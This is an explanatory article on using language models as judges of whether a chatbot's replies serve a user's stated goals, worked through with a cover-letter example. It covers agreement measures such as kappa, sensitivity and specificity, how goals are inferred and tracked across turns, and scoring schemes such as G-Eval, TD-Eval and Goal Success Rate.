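# Using Language Models to Judge Whether a Chatbot's Reply Serves the User's Stated Goal

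## What the method is and how agreement is measured

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue any text it is given. A chatbot is a language model that holds a conversation. A language model can also assess a chatbot's replies, and researchers then call it a judge. Many judges score replies for general quality, but some have the narrower job of checking each reply against what the user said they wanted.

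Suppose a user pastes in a 300-word cover letter and asks the chatbot to cut it to 150 words, the limit on an employer's application form, and to keep the paragraph about her volunteer work. The chatbot returns a letter that reads better than the original and keeps the volunteering paragraph, but runs to 320 words. Anyone who saw only the new letter would probably think well of it. A judge would receive the conversation, the reply and the two requests, and decide whether the reply serves each request. The right answer is yes for the volunteering paragraph and no for the length.

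Each of these requests is a stated goal, meaning something the user has said in the conversation that they want, in their own words or a close paraphrase. A turn is one user message and the chatbot reply that follows it. A verdict is the judge's output for one reply and one goal, and can be a category or a score. *OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat interface in which the judge classifies the reply as confirming, contradicting or ignoring the goal, then adds an explanation and phrases from the reply as evidence. The rubric is the written criteria the judge must apply. For the cover letter, a rubric might need to specify whether 155 words is close enough.

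The verdict differs from both satisfaction and task success. Satisfaction is how pleased the user says they are, and a user may love the new version of the letter and forget about the limit. Task success is whether the user in fact got the thing done, as determined by a check that doesn't depend on anyone's impression. Whether the application form accepts the letter is evidence of task success. A letter can do well on any one of these three measures and poorly on another.

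### From telephone timetables to model judges

Researchers were separating these ideas long before chatbots ran on language models. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) dealt with spoken systems, such as those that give train times. In one of its examples, a caller wants to travel from Torino to Milano, and the system asks whether he wants to go from Trento to Milano. The question is well formed but has the wrong city. This system confirmed every item before moving on and took 23 utterances, while another confirmed items in passing and took 10. Earlier work had found that the slower system completed more transactions, but researchers had no way to tell whether that mattered more than the other system's speed.

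PARADISE settles the trade-off by asking users how satisfied they were. The evaluator first writes the task down as a list of items that the two sides must exchange, such as the departure city and the time of day, and compares what they actually exchanged with the correct values. This gives a measure of task success. The evaluator then counts costs, such as the number of utterances and the number spent on repairing misunderstandings. Linear regression, a standard method for fitting weights to data, finds the combination of success and costs that best predicts the users' survey ratings:

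performance = α × N(success) − [w₁ × N(cost₁) + w₂ × N(cost₂) + …]

Here α and the w's are the fitted weights, and N expresses each quantity in standard deviations from its mean so that all are on a common scale. The worked example illustrates the procedure with invented data for 16 users. Task success gets a weight of 0.40 and repair utterances 0.78, while the total number of utterances drops out. Walker and colleagues warned against applying a fitted formula to other systems or tasks, and later experiments reviewed in the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) showed that the framework could not distinguish between different groups of users.

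A survey at the end of a conversation also does little to identify which reply went wrong, so researchers began to collect ratings turn by turn. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, hired 40 annotators to rate 6,800 dialogues at every turn, from 1 to 5. The annotators, who were not the users, read existing dialogues and based each rating on the conversation so far, before the user's next message. The scale was labelled satisfaction but defined by how well the system handled the request. A 1 meant that the system failed to understand and fulfil the request, and a 5 meant that it did so completely and efficiently. About 83% of the ratings were 3s. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) added a smaller set from conversations about films, in which workers rated three replies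 per conversation and then the whole conversation.

Researchers used such data to train specialised predictors. Model judges became common after 2023. That year, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) showed how well a general-purpose model could judge answers given only written instructions. MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and said which was better. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, did the same. The paper's main argument for using a model in place of human raters was that GPT-4 agreed with the people on 85% of votes, while the people agreed with one another on 81%.

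Those two figures leave out ties. With ties included, and with GPT-4's verdict counted as a tie whenever swapping the order of the two answers changed it, agreement on the first questions was 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% among people. Random voting would give 50% agreement without ties and 33% with them. The 85% measured how often GPT-4 and a person preferred the same answer, not whether that answer served a stated goal. It is also dated, because many models have since overtaken GPT-4.

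### General quality and one user's goal

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, distinguishes preference evaluation, in which the judge compares several outputs, from grading, in which it assesses each one alone against a rubric or an answer key. Checking a reply against a stated goal is grading, but a judge can grade a reply without considering the goal. Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench rubric for single answers lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and asks for one score out of 10. The 320-word cover letter could do well on most of these criteria, while a clumsy 140-word letter might do worse even though it is the one that fits the form. Zheng and colleagues list combining such qualities into a single score as a limitation of their work.

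Satisfaction also depends on personal taste. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, point out that a concise recommendation may satisfy a user who likes direct answers and disappoint one who expects detailed steps. A judge needs to know something about the user to predict those reactions, and the researchers' system draws on each user's past ratings. A stated goal is also specific to one user, but judging a reply against it requires less knowledge of that person because anyone who reads the conversation can see the goal.

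Developers probably use judges' verdicts the most. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) notes that the rates judges produce inform decisions to release a model and ablation studies, which remove one component of a system to see what changes. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) points to hundreds of documented deployments in commercial systems. Researchers use judges to compare models, while OnGoal shows the verdicts to the person having the conversation. A judge can give an accurate average over thousands of replies, which is mostly what a developer needs, and still be wrong too often on single replies to help a user.

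### Measuring agreement on 100 turns

Researchers test a judge by comparing its ratings with people's ratings of the same replies. "The human standard" refers to both the people's ratings and the people who gave them. The table shows an invented case of 100 turns, each with one stated goal.

| | Judge passes the reply | Judge fails the reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say it serves the goal | 88 | 2 | 90 |
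| People say it does not | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of turns on which the judge and the people gave the same answer. Here they agreed on 88 + 3 = 91 turns, or 91%. A program that passed every reply without reading it would agree with the people on 90 turns, only one fewer.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The people passed 90% of the replies and the judge passed 95%. If both had handed out passes at those rates without regard to the replies, they would both have passed 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the turns and both have failed 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%. Chance agreement is therefore 86%. Kappa takes the agreement above that level and divides it by the most that was available:

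kappa = (0.91 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.05 / 0.14 ≈ 0.36

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement, which is what the program that passes everything would score. Raw agreement can also look much higher than kappa in real data. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a case with raw agreement of 80% and a kappa of 0.59. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, and the one with the highest kappa had a kappa of 0.51 and raw agreement, excluding ties, of 85%.

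Kappa does not show which way the judge errs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures from medical testing that do. Sensitivity is the share of replies serving the goal, by the human standard, that the judge passes (88 of 90, or 98%). Specificity is the share of replies failing the goal, by the same standard, that the judge fails (3 of 10, or 30%). This judge is lenient, meaning that it hardly ever rejects a good reply but passes most bad ones. If the user with the cover letter relied on such a judge, most of the passes she saw would be correct (88 of 95), but a reply that missed her goal would still pass 70% of the time. The 30% is a rough figure because it rests on only ten bad replies, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%.

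Developers meet the same fault as a distorted average. The pass rate that a judge reports follows from its two error rates and the true rate:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

In the table, this gives a reported rate of 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.70, or 95%, when the true rate is 90%. The same judge would report 84% for a chatbot that serves the goal only half the time. Collot and colleagues show that the reported difference between two systems is also smaller than the true difference, which is multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a quantity known as Youden's J. Here J is about 0.28, so a real improvement of 10 points would appear as just under 3.

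The calculation for the weaker chatbot assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the mix of good and bad replies changes. Neither depends on the mix by definition, but in practice a judge may find one chatbot's failures harder to spot than another's. Kappa does depend on the mix. With the table's sensitivity and specificity and an even split of good and bad replies, raw agreement drops to 64% and kappa to 0.28. With 99 good replies in 100, raw agreement rises to 97% but kappa falls to 0.16. Statisticians have long known this as the paradox of high agreement and low kappa, and *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out because of it. The paper's test sets are uneven by design, and on one of them the human raters initially agreed on 49 of 50 items. It prefers raw agreement and two other coefficients, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which estimate chance agreement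 differently. For the 100 turns above, they come to 0.82 and about 0.90. These coefficients may be a fair way to show that careful people agree with one another, but if a judge's main task is to catch replies that miss the goal, such high scores would hide the seven bad replies it missed.

Collot and colleagues go further and argue that kappa is the wrong tool for choosing a judge. They say that it measures consistency between two raters, and that correcting for chance is irrelevant once the right answers are known. They report a case from safety testing in which about 8% of the replies broke the rules. One judge caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the harmless replies. Another caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. The second judge had higher raw accuracy, 90% to 85%, although it missed far more violations.

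Their argument is strongest where the right answers are known. Whether a reply serves a goal is often a matter of opinion, and in those cases every figure in this section means little unless the reader knows whose opinions set the standard. Sun and colleagues' annotators, working from one written scale, reached 0.57 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. The healthcare review describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

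When verdicts are scores rather than passes or fails, studies often report a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the judge's ordering of the replies matches people's. It does not measure whether the scores themselves match. A judge that scored every reply exactly one point higher than people did would have a perfect rank correlation, but with the same passing score it could pass many replies that people would fail.

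## Turning what the user says into goals that can be judged

Every measure of agreement between the judge and human raters assumes that both assessed the same goal. But users seldom list their goals. They mention them in passing, add to them and change their minds, so someone has to work out what the user currently wants before anyone can judge a reply against it.

Suppose a job applicant asks a chatbot for a cover letter for an office manager's post, under 250 words and in a plain tone. In her second message, she says the letter should also explain why she had no job from 2022 to 2024, when she was looking after her father. The chatbot writes a 235-word letter. Her third message is just "Can you add more detail?" A judge that receives only the conversation and the next reply has to decide whether the 250-word limit still applies and what the extra detail should be about, and it does this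 without stating either decision. If it fails the reply, nobody can tell whether it misread the letter or misunderstood what the applicant wanted. An explicit list of goals makes it possible to tell these errors apart and to judge each goal separately, and the applicant can correct the list if it is wrong.

### How OnGoal builds its list

OnGoal, the chat interface that Coscia and colleagues built, makes its list of goals with two prompts to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that runs separately from the chatbot. In the infer stage, GPT-4o must copy word for word every clause in the user's latest message that is a question, request, offer or suggestion. It must also label each clause by type and add a one-sentence summary of how to address it. The researchers took the four types from work on turn-taking in human conversation and adapted them to writing tasks. For example, "I want to write a story"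 is a request, "You should make the story happy" is a suggestion, and "Why did you include a dog in the story?" is a question. "I think the story should be longer" seems to be the example of an offer, but it could equally be a suggestion.

Copying the clause guards against invention, since a program can check whether those words occur in the message. It can't check the summary this way. Reading one message at a time can also miss what the user is requesting. If the chatbot proposes a shorter opening and the user answers "yes, do that", her message contains a request but doesn't mention the shorter opening.

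In the merge stage, the model receives two numbered lists, the old goals and the newly inferred ones, and nothing else from the conversation. It can replace an old goal with a new one that contradicts it, combine two similar goals into one, or keep a goal that is unique. For each item on the updated list it reports the operation and the numbers of the goals that went into it, which makes the item's history traceable. A careful person would write the applicant's list like this:

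| After | Goals in force |
|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 1. Write a cover letter for an office manager's post. 2. Keep it under 250 words. 3. Use a plain tone. |
| Turn 2 | 1. Write a cover letter for an office manager's post. 2. Keep it under 250 words. 3. Use a plain tone. 4. Explain the gap in employment from 2022 to 2024. |
| Turn 3 | 1. Write a cover letter for an office manager's post. 2. Keep it under 250 words. 3. Use a plain tone. 4. Explain the gap in employment from 2022 to 2024. 5. Add more detail (she has not said about what). |

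The fact that she was looking after her father is not a goal, so it stays off the list, but a judge will need it to check the explanation.

At turn 2, the merge stage only has to keep all four goals. At turn 3, any of the three operations would be defensible. Keeping everything gives the list in the table. Combining might join the new request to goal 4 and produce "explain the gap in more detail", which the applicant never said. Replacing would treat the request for more detail as contradicting the word limit and drop the limit. Whether the two conflict depends on the length of the current letter, which is 14 words under the limit, but the merging model is not given the letter.

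Nobody has measured how often these two stages get the list right. In Coscia and colleagues' user study, participants with a stripped-down interface rated the accuracy of the infer stage at 3.6 out of 5, while those with the full interface rated it at 4.1 and the merge stage at 4.0. Each group had only ten people. The researchers had also set the six main goals in advance and locked them, so the ratings concern only the other goals the model inferred.

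### Goals that finish and goals that stay in force

A goal such as getting a question answered is finished once the chatbot answers it, but a word limit applies to every draft. OnGoal's list doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of goal. Until the user marks an answered question as complete, it stays on the list and later replies can seem to ignore it.

*Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents User Goal State Tracking, a method that gives different goals different rules. It was built for user simulators, which are language models that play the user so that developers can test a chatbot without recruiting people. Simulators tend to drift from their assigned goals. The method first uses GPT-4o to split a written description of the simulated user's goal into parts. Task objectives are things to get done, such as booking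 a flight. Requirements (one checked bag) and preferences (an aisle seat, though a window seat will do) attach to an objective. The remaining parts are facts about the user and rules for how she behaves, such as revealing little about herself.

After every turn, a second model updates the status of each part separately. Objectives and requirements start as incomplete and can become complete, or attempted if the user tried but was stopped by something outside her control. Facts and rules of behaviour start as aligned and become permanently misaligned at the first lapse. Preferences start as misaligned and become aligned once the user voices them.

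Mehri and colleagues checked both steps against human annotations. They split 30 goals by hand and found that 98% of the parts GPT-4o produced were correct, and that it found 96% of the parts it should have. Ten annotators tracked the statuses in 30 conversations, and the second model matched them 85.7% of the time. Agreement was lowest for rules of behaviour, at 73%, and was 81% for requirements, the category closest to a word limit.

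The same decomposition can be used to judge a chatbot, with each condition still attached to the task it belongs to. The accuracy figures apply less well, because GPT-4o was splitting goals that somebody had already written out in full, which is probably easier than identifying them in a chat as it unfolds. The statuses need rewriting because they describe what the user does, not what the chatbot does. A preference counts as aligned once the simulated user has mentioned it, however the chatbot responds. Mehri and colleagues also count an attempted objective as a success. That is fair to a simulated user whom the airline's system has blocked, but a judge that applied the same rule to the chatbot would pass a reply that failed the user.

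*Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a newer tracker with separate statuses for failure and for the user's own error. A completed goal stays complete unless the conversation clearly shows that something undid it. This makes sense for a flight booking but would go wrong for the cover letter, where a 235-word draft meets the limit at turn 2 and a 310-word draft breaks it at turn 3, so the limit has to be judged again for each draft. The tracker is also not allowed to add goals after the start. That rule keeps out invented goals but would miss everything the applicant asked for after her first message.

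It helps to store goals separately from their statuses, whichever statuses are used. *Intent-Driven Situation Tracking for User-Centric Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) proposes a similar separation between grounded facts and judgments about the state of the task. The applicant's request is on record, but whether a letter fulfills it is a judgment. Storing the two separately keeps a wrong verdict at turn 2 from changing the goal at turn 3.

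### Several tasks in one conversation

If the applicant then asks for a soup recipe, the 250-word limit should no longer apply. Goal segmentation is the task of finding where one goal ends and the next begins. *Joint Goal Segmentation and Goal Success Prediction on Multi-Domain Conversations* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that does this for Amazon's Alexa. In the paper's example, a user asks for music and then, halfway through the conversation, asks for a lamp to be turned on. The model labels each turn as starting a goal or continuing one, using the two turns before it, the two turns after it and the time between them.

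Wang and colleagues tested the model on about 30,000 dialogues, using the majority vote of three annotators as the right answer. The model placed boundaries correctly 3.5 percentage points less often than a single annotator did, and 4.4 points less often when the dialogue had more than one turn. They report only these differences, not the model's accuracy. A judge working during the conversation would also have less information, because it cannot read two turns ahead.

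In *Mind the Goal* (Piskala, Chen and colleagues, 2025), three general-purpose language models judged each turn of a workplace chatbot's conversations. They judged whether the user had started a new goal and whether the reply had succeeded, and the majority answer was used. Human experts stepped in when all three models disagreed, although three models cannot all give different answers to a yes-or-no question. People and models disagreed in 13% of dialogues, but this figure combines disagreements about where goals began and ended with disagreements about the quality of a reply.

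A misplaced boundary between goals can change the results substantially. Piskala and colleagues count a goal as successful only if every turn in it succeeded. Suppose a conversation contains two tasks of two turns each, and only the last reply is bad. With the boundary in the right place, the success rate is one in two. If the models miss the boundary, they treat the conversation as one failed goal, and the rate is zero. If they add a boundary before the bad reply, the rate is two in three. When a judge scores single replies, a missed boundary would make it apply the letter's word limit to the soup recipe, and a false boundary would make it drop the limit while the applicant was still working on her letter.

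Both methods assume that a goal occupies an unbroken run of turns. Piskala and colleagues list this as a limitation, since users return to earlier topics, and add that their approach is poorly suited to open-ended writing such as emails. The cover letter poses another problem, because all three of the applicant's turns belong to one task, so segmentation would find one goal where her list has five. Segmentation can help identify which task a list belongs to, but the goals on the list have to come from another source.

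### Vague and conflicting goals

"Add more detail" is vague. If the goal list repeats the applicant's words, almost any longer letter will satisfy them, so the judge will tend to be lenient. If the model writing the list picks one reading, such as more detail about the gap, the judge may fail a letter that expands on her experience instead, even though she may have wanted that. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates synthetic conversations for testing judges, treats it as a flaw when a chatbot picks one reading of an ambiguous question and answers confidently instead of asking. The same standard seems right for a model that writes the goal list.

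Asking the applicant one question removes the error if she knows what she wants, but some people only find out when they see a draft. If she confirms "use a plain tone", that goal belongs on the list, but the rubric still has to define how plain the tone must be.

Conflicts between goals are also common. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, is based on the observation that users often refine, modify or contradict their earlier requests. The judge's error depends on how the merge stage handled the conflict. If "add more detail" has replaced the 250-word limit, the judge will pass a 320-word letter on every remaining goal. If the model has combined the two into "add more detail while staying under 250 words", the judge must give one verdict on two conditions, and a fail will not show which one the letter broke. Keeping the two goals separate is safer. If they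 exclude each other, any letter will fail at least one, but that accurately reflects the conflict in the user's requests.

In RankJudge's conversations, a good chatbot points out a genuine conflict with an earlier instruction and asks the user about it. Only the applicant knows whether 250 words is a firm limit. If it is, both goals still apply, and the chatbot has to cut something else to make room. Asking helps less when the user is not free to choose. Coscia and colleagues had participants write an article for two bosses, one who wanted formal language and one who wanted informal language, so the participants could not have dropped either goal even if asked.

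### Goals the user has changed, dropped or never stated

Language models are bad at disregarding what a user has withdrawn. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spread each of 414 tasks in mathematics, coding, databases and tool use over several messages. In one version, the user proposes a change and then rejects it, so the right answer stays the same. Average accuracy across eight models was 55.4% without the proposal and 47.4% when the user proposed and rejected it. When the user accepted the change, accuracy was 49.9%. Even two neutral questions about a requirement lowered accuracy from 55.4% to 51.0%.

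Chen and colleagues looked at cases that a model had got right without the proposal and wrong with it. The rejected content appeared in 59.6% of the wrong answers after a rejection, and the replaced content in 31.0% after an accepted change. The researchers conclude that models tend to treat whatever the user has mentioned as still in effect. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) also reports that performance drops substantially when users reveal details late, revise them or switch to another task. These models were carrying out tasks, not judging replies, but a judge reads the same kind of conversation and probably has similar problems.

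Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, treat the user's current wishes as a set of goals G that changes through three operations:

- add g: G becomes G ∪ {g}
- delete g: G becomes G \ {g}
- replace g with g′: G becomes (G \ {g}) ∪ {g′}

OnGoal's merge stage has no operation for deleting a goal. If the applicant wrote "forget about the tone", the infer stage would probably treat that as a new request, and the merge stage could at best replace "use a plain tone" with a goal that no reply can fail, such as "tone does not matter". At worst, it would keep both goals, and the judge would then fail letters for ignoring a wish the applicant had given up, which lowers its sensitivity.

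Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an explicit record of current goals helps. Their tracker updates the record after each message, and when it removes a goal, it also removes any conclusions the model had drawn from that goal. On 125 tasks, the tracker raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467. Two existing tools that compress the conversation without working out what is still current scored 0.354 and 0.392. However, the tracker showed no clear advantage over plain recaps that used the same number of model calls and the same amount of text. The experiment is therefore better evidence for restating what is current in any form than for using a structured list.

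The model may also add goals that the user never stated. Given a request for a cover letter, it might infer "sound enthusiastic", and the judge would then mark down a letter that was as plain as the applicant wanted. An inferred goal belongs on the list of stated goals only if the user accepts it. Showing her the list lets her accept or remove it, although people may also accept a plausible goal that they had never cared about.

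A missing goal is probably harder for the user to notice, since nothing on the screen shows that it is missing. A test of the judge can also miss it if the human raters work from the same list as the judge. They may agree with the judge on every listed goal, and the missing one will not affect the score.

Confirmation is useful only if it is recent, because the list the applicant approved at turn 1 is out of date by turn 2. It is unknown how much recent confirmation would improve a judge's verdicts. OnGoal lets users lock a goal against merging, mark it complete or restore one that the model has merged away, but Coscia and colleagues switched these controls off for their study. The nearest evidence is from Zhang and colleagues, who had one model act for a simulated user on 100 tasks. When the user never restated her final wishes, the model's average score for partly completed work was 0.103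 lower than when it had them from the start. A full restatement at the end removed that gap, but the share of tasks completed in full did not change.

Even a perfect list of the user's goals may not be enough. On the 125 tasks, Zhang and colleagues also gave the model the true final goals along with the earlier conversation, and it scored 0.549. It scored 0.778 when it received the final task in a single message, without that conversation to mislead it.

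## How the judge scores a reply

Once the goals are listed, the judge can compare each one with the chatbot's latest reply. Suppose the job applicant asks for more detail and the chatbot replies with a 310-word letter, although one of her five goals is "Keep it under 250 words".

### One judgment from input to output

OnGoal checks replies in its third stage, evaluate, and Coscia and colleagues print the full prompt. It tells GPT-4o to expect human dialogue and a response "from you, an assistant", and then states a single goal, so five goals take five calls. GPT-4o must return one of the three labels (confirm, contradict or ignore), a one-sentence explanation and clauses copied word for word from the reply. A good output for the word limit would be:

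- Category: contradict
- Explanation: The letter has 310 words, which is over the limit of 250.
- Examples: none

The last field is empty because no clause in a letter shows how long the letter is. Quotation works well for a goal such as explaining the gap in employment, where the judge can point to the sentence that explains it, but poorly for an ignored goal, where the evidence is that something is missing. GPT-4o is prompted for examples in every case, so it will probably quote something anyway. As with the goal list, a program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the source text, but not that they support the verdict.

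The prompt names the three categories without defining them. Suppose the letter is full of phrases like "passionate about operational excellence". That could count as contradicting the goal of a plain tone or as ignoring it. Or suppose the chatbot introduces the letter with "Here it is, in under 250 words". A judge could take that sentence as confirming the goal. A rubric for the word limit could remove most of this doubt:

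- Confirm: the letter itself has fewer than 250 words, whatever the chatbot says about its length.
- Contradict: the letter has 250 words or more.
- Ignore: the reply contains no letter.

The counting is best left to a program, which can pass the number to the judge.

The judge can check the length without the earlier conversation, but it needs that conversation to check the explanation of the gap. If the letter said that the applicant had spent two years travelling, the judge could detect the error only by reading her second message. Coscia and colleagues say that this stage takes the goals and the reply as inputs, but the prompt also mentions dialogue, so it is unclear how much of the conversation GPT-4o sees.

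Making a separate call for each goal helps keep a good impression of the tone from influencing the verdict on length. But no call covers both the word limit and the request for more detail, so the judge cannot report that the two conflict. OnGoal also applies every goal to the whole reply, which makes it a poor fit for requests about a single paragraph. Coscia and colleagues did not test its verdicts against expert labels, which they list as a limitation.

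The order of the output may matter too. A language model writes its output in sequence, and OnGoal's prompt puts the category before the explanation, so the explanation can't influence the category. The prompt that Piskala and colleagues wrote for their workplace chatbot puts the reasoning before the verdict. There is some evidence that asking a judge for explanations helps. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation*, found that ChatGPT's ratings were consistently closer to people's when it was asked to explain them.

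Newer reasoning models work through a problem before answering, so the order probably matters less for them. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten such models check 600 answers against an answer key. Reducing the models' reasoning effort from medium to low didn't change their accuracy or the direction of their errors.

### Labels, scores and comparisons

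A yes-or-no judge would fail the 310-word letter on length. OnGoal's three labels also distinguish breaking a goal from ignoring it, which can help a user decide what to do next. If the chatbot ignored a request, repeating it may be enough. But the labels have no natural order, so a developer can count them but not average them.

A scale can express partial success. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, had OpenAI's o1 model rate messages from 1 to 5 against a goal and a user profile. The messages came from simulated users, not from a chatbot, but the rubric would work for either:

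| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ignores or contradicts the goal and profile |
| 2 | Captures only fragments of what was intended |
| 3 | Reflects part of the goal but omits important details or adds irrelevant ones |
| 4 | Faithful apart from minor omissions or additions |
| 5 | Fully faithful, with nothing irrelevant or incorrect |

The lowest level merges the two failures that OnGoal separates. The middle levels depend on what counts as important. If the 310-word letter meets the applicant's other four goals, it would score 3 from a judge that treats the word limit as an important detail and 4 from one that treats going over it as a minor lapse. The judge returns only the number, so nobody can see which view it took. It also receives a reference response to compare the message with, which a judge in a live chat would not usually have.

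Pairwise comparison, as in the MT-Bench experiment, can also record how much better one reply is than the other. *PopAlign* (2024) has the judge write its own answer first and then choose a verdict, ranging from A being significantly better to B being significantly better, with ties allowed. Pairwise comparison is useful for choosing between two chatbots, although the order of the replies can affect the result. It would not help the applicant much, because a 310-word letter can beat a 400-word one and still be too long.

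### G-Eval's weighted score

Judges that score on a scale tend to produce many ties. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, noticed that models usually gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, and that on some tasks one number, such as 3, dominated. Their solution uses the probability that the model assigns to each possible score. If p(s) is the probability of score s, then:

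score = Σ p(s) × s = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + … + p(5) × 5

GPT-4 did not reveal these probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by asking for each score 20 times and counting the answers. Here is an invented result for two cover letters:

| Score | Times given to letter A | Times given to letter B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 11 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 |

The most common score is 4 for both letters. The weighted scores separate them:

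letter A = 0.10 × 3 + 0.60 × 4 + 0.30 × 5 = 4.20

letter B = 0.40 × 3 + 0.55 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 3.65

Weighting helped modestly. On news summaries, it raised GPT-4's average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.502 to 0.514, and the older GPT-3.5's from 0.346 to 0.401. On a second measure of rank correlation, GPT-4 did better without weighting (0.446 versus 0.418), which Liu and colleagues attributed to how that measure treats ties. Wu, Hossain and colleagues (2025) later matched and often beat G-Eval without weighting, using a prompt that makes the judge explain its ratings.

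The average can also hide how much the judge's scores vary. Ten 1s and ten 5s give a score of 3, and so do twenty 3s, but in the first case the scores conflict on whether the letter met the goal at all. With a yes-or-no verdict coded as 1 and 0, the formula gives the share of yes verdicts. A result of 0.7 means that 14 of 20 verdicts were yes. It does not mean that the letter has a 70% chance of serving the goal, because a lenient judge could pass a bad letter every time.

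### Scoring a turn, a goal or a conversation

A verdict can cover one reply, all the replies that deal with one goal, or the whole conversation. A measure based on the whole conversation can miss an error in a single reply. In an example from *TD-Eval* (Acikgoz, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot suggests a restaurant although its database search found none. Later turns replace the suggestion, and the conversation gets full marks on two standard measures of task completion.

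TD-Eval therefore has GPT-4o give every reply three scores from 1 to 5, for how well it fits the conversation, agrees with the database, and follows the service's rules. The judge sees the database results, which it needed to catch the invented restaurant. The stated goal has no score of its own, though the first score includes relevance to the user's latest request.

Average scores of 4.2 and 4.0 per turn do not show which chatbot served users better overall, so Acikgoz and colleagues also have GPT-4o compare whole conversations in pairs. They use the results to calculate Elo ratings, as in chess. Every chatbot starts at 1,000 and gains more points for beating a stronger opponent than a weaker one.

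The two methods ranked some models differently. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B averaged 4.39 per turn and GPT-4o averaged 4.20, but on the leaderboard for whole conversations GPT-4o came second of seven and Llama fifth. This difference is hard to interpret because GPT-4o was also the judge and the ratings in the paper's text differ from those in its leaderboard. Both sets of ratings put Claude 3.5 Sonnet first, but Mistral Large is second in one and fourth in the other.

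To check TD-Eval's scores against human judgment, nine annotators rated 90 conversations with 490 turns. Their agreement with TD-Eval, measured by Gwet's AC1, was 0.56 for single turns and 0.57 for whole conversations. Their agreement with the standard completion measures was 0.41. In an earlier round, ten annotators had an agreement of 0.56 with each other, and nearly 90% of their ratings were 4s and 5s. If ratings in the main set were also this skewed toward high scores, the agreement figures are weak evidence of how many bad replies the judge caught.

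#### Goal Success Rate

Piskala and colleagues evaluate each goal as a whole. Their Goal Success Rate is the percentage of goals for which every reply succeeded. This rule is deliberately strict. If the first answer is wrong and the user gets the right one after rephrasing the question, the goal still counts as a failure because the user had to do extra work.

The chatbot, called AIDA, answers employees' questions about things like leave and expenses. It succeeded on 78% of all goals but on only 66% of those that took more than one turn. Piskala and colleagues conclude that complex conversations are riskier. Some of the gap may come from the scoring rule, since a goal that takes more turns has more chances to fail. If every reply had an independent 90% chance of success, a one-turn goal would succeed 90% of the time and a three-turn goal 73%.

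The judges also assign each failed turn one of seven causes, and a failed goal takes the cause of its earliest failed turn. In a sample of 1,915 goals, 427 failed, most often because the chatbot found no relevant information (164), misunderstood the user (116) or found the wrong information (70). These counts can help developers decide which problems to look at first, but this method treats the first failure as the most important. The published prompt also numbers the causes differently from the paper's list. Unless the researchers converted one set of codes into the other, the breakdown mislabels some failures.

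The prompt tells the judges to consider the user's follow-up messages as well as the reply. A message such as "no, I meant last year's policy" is strong evidence that the previous reply failed. A judge that scores the reply before the user responds lacks this evidence. But follow-ups also reflect the user's satisfaction, which can skew the verdict because some users complain about a correct answer and others accept a wrong one.

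In the human check, expert reviewers worked from the same guidelines as the three judging models. They agreed with the models' labels in about 75% of cases. In the rest, they disagreed on at least one of three things: where a goal began, whether a turn succeeded, or why it failed. Disagreement was highest on why a turn failed, at 17%. Piskala and colleagues blame unclear guidelines for much of the disagreement.

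They also report that AIDA's Goal Success Rate rose from 63% to 79% over six months. Their results section gives slightly different figures, 64% in February and 78% in April. They credit new capabilities, including better sources, stronger models and the ability to ask clarifying questions. That is plausible, but the rise does not validate the judges, because the judges produced both numbers. Suppose that AIDA's true success rate stayed at 60% and the judges always passed 95% of the successful goals. The reported rates would then be:

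with specificity of 85%: 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 63%

with specificity of 45%: 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.55 = 79%

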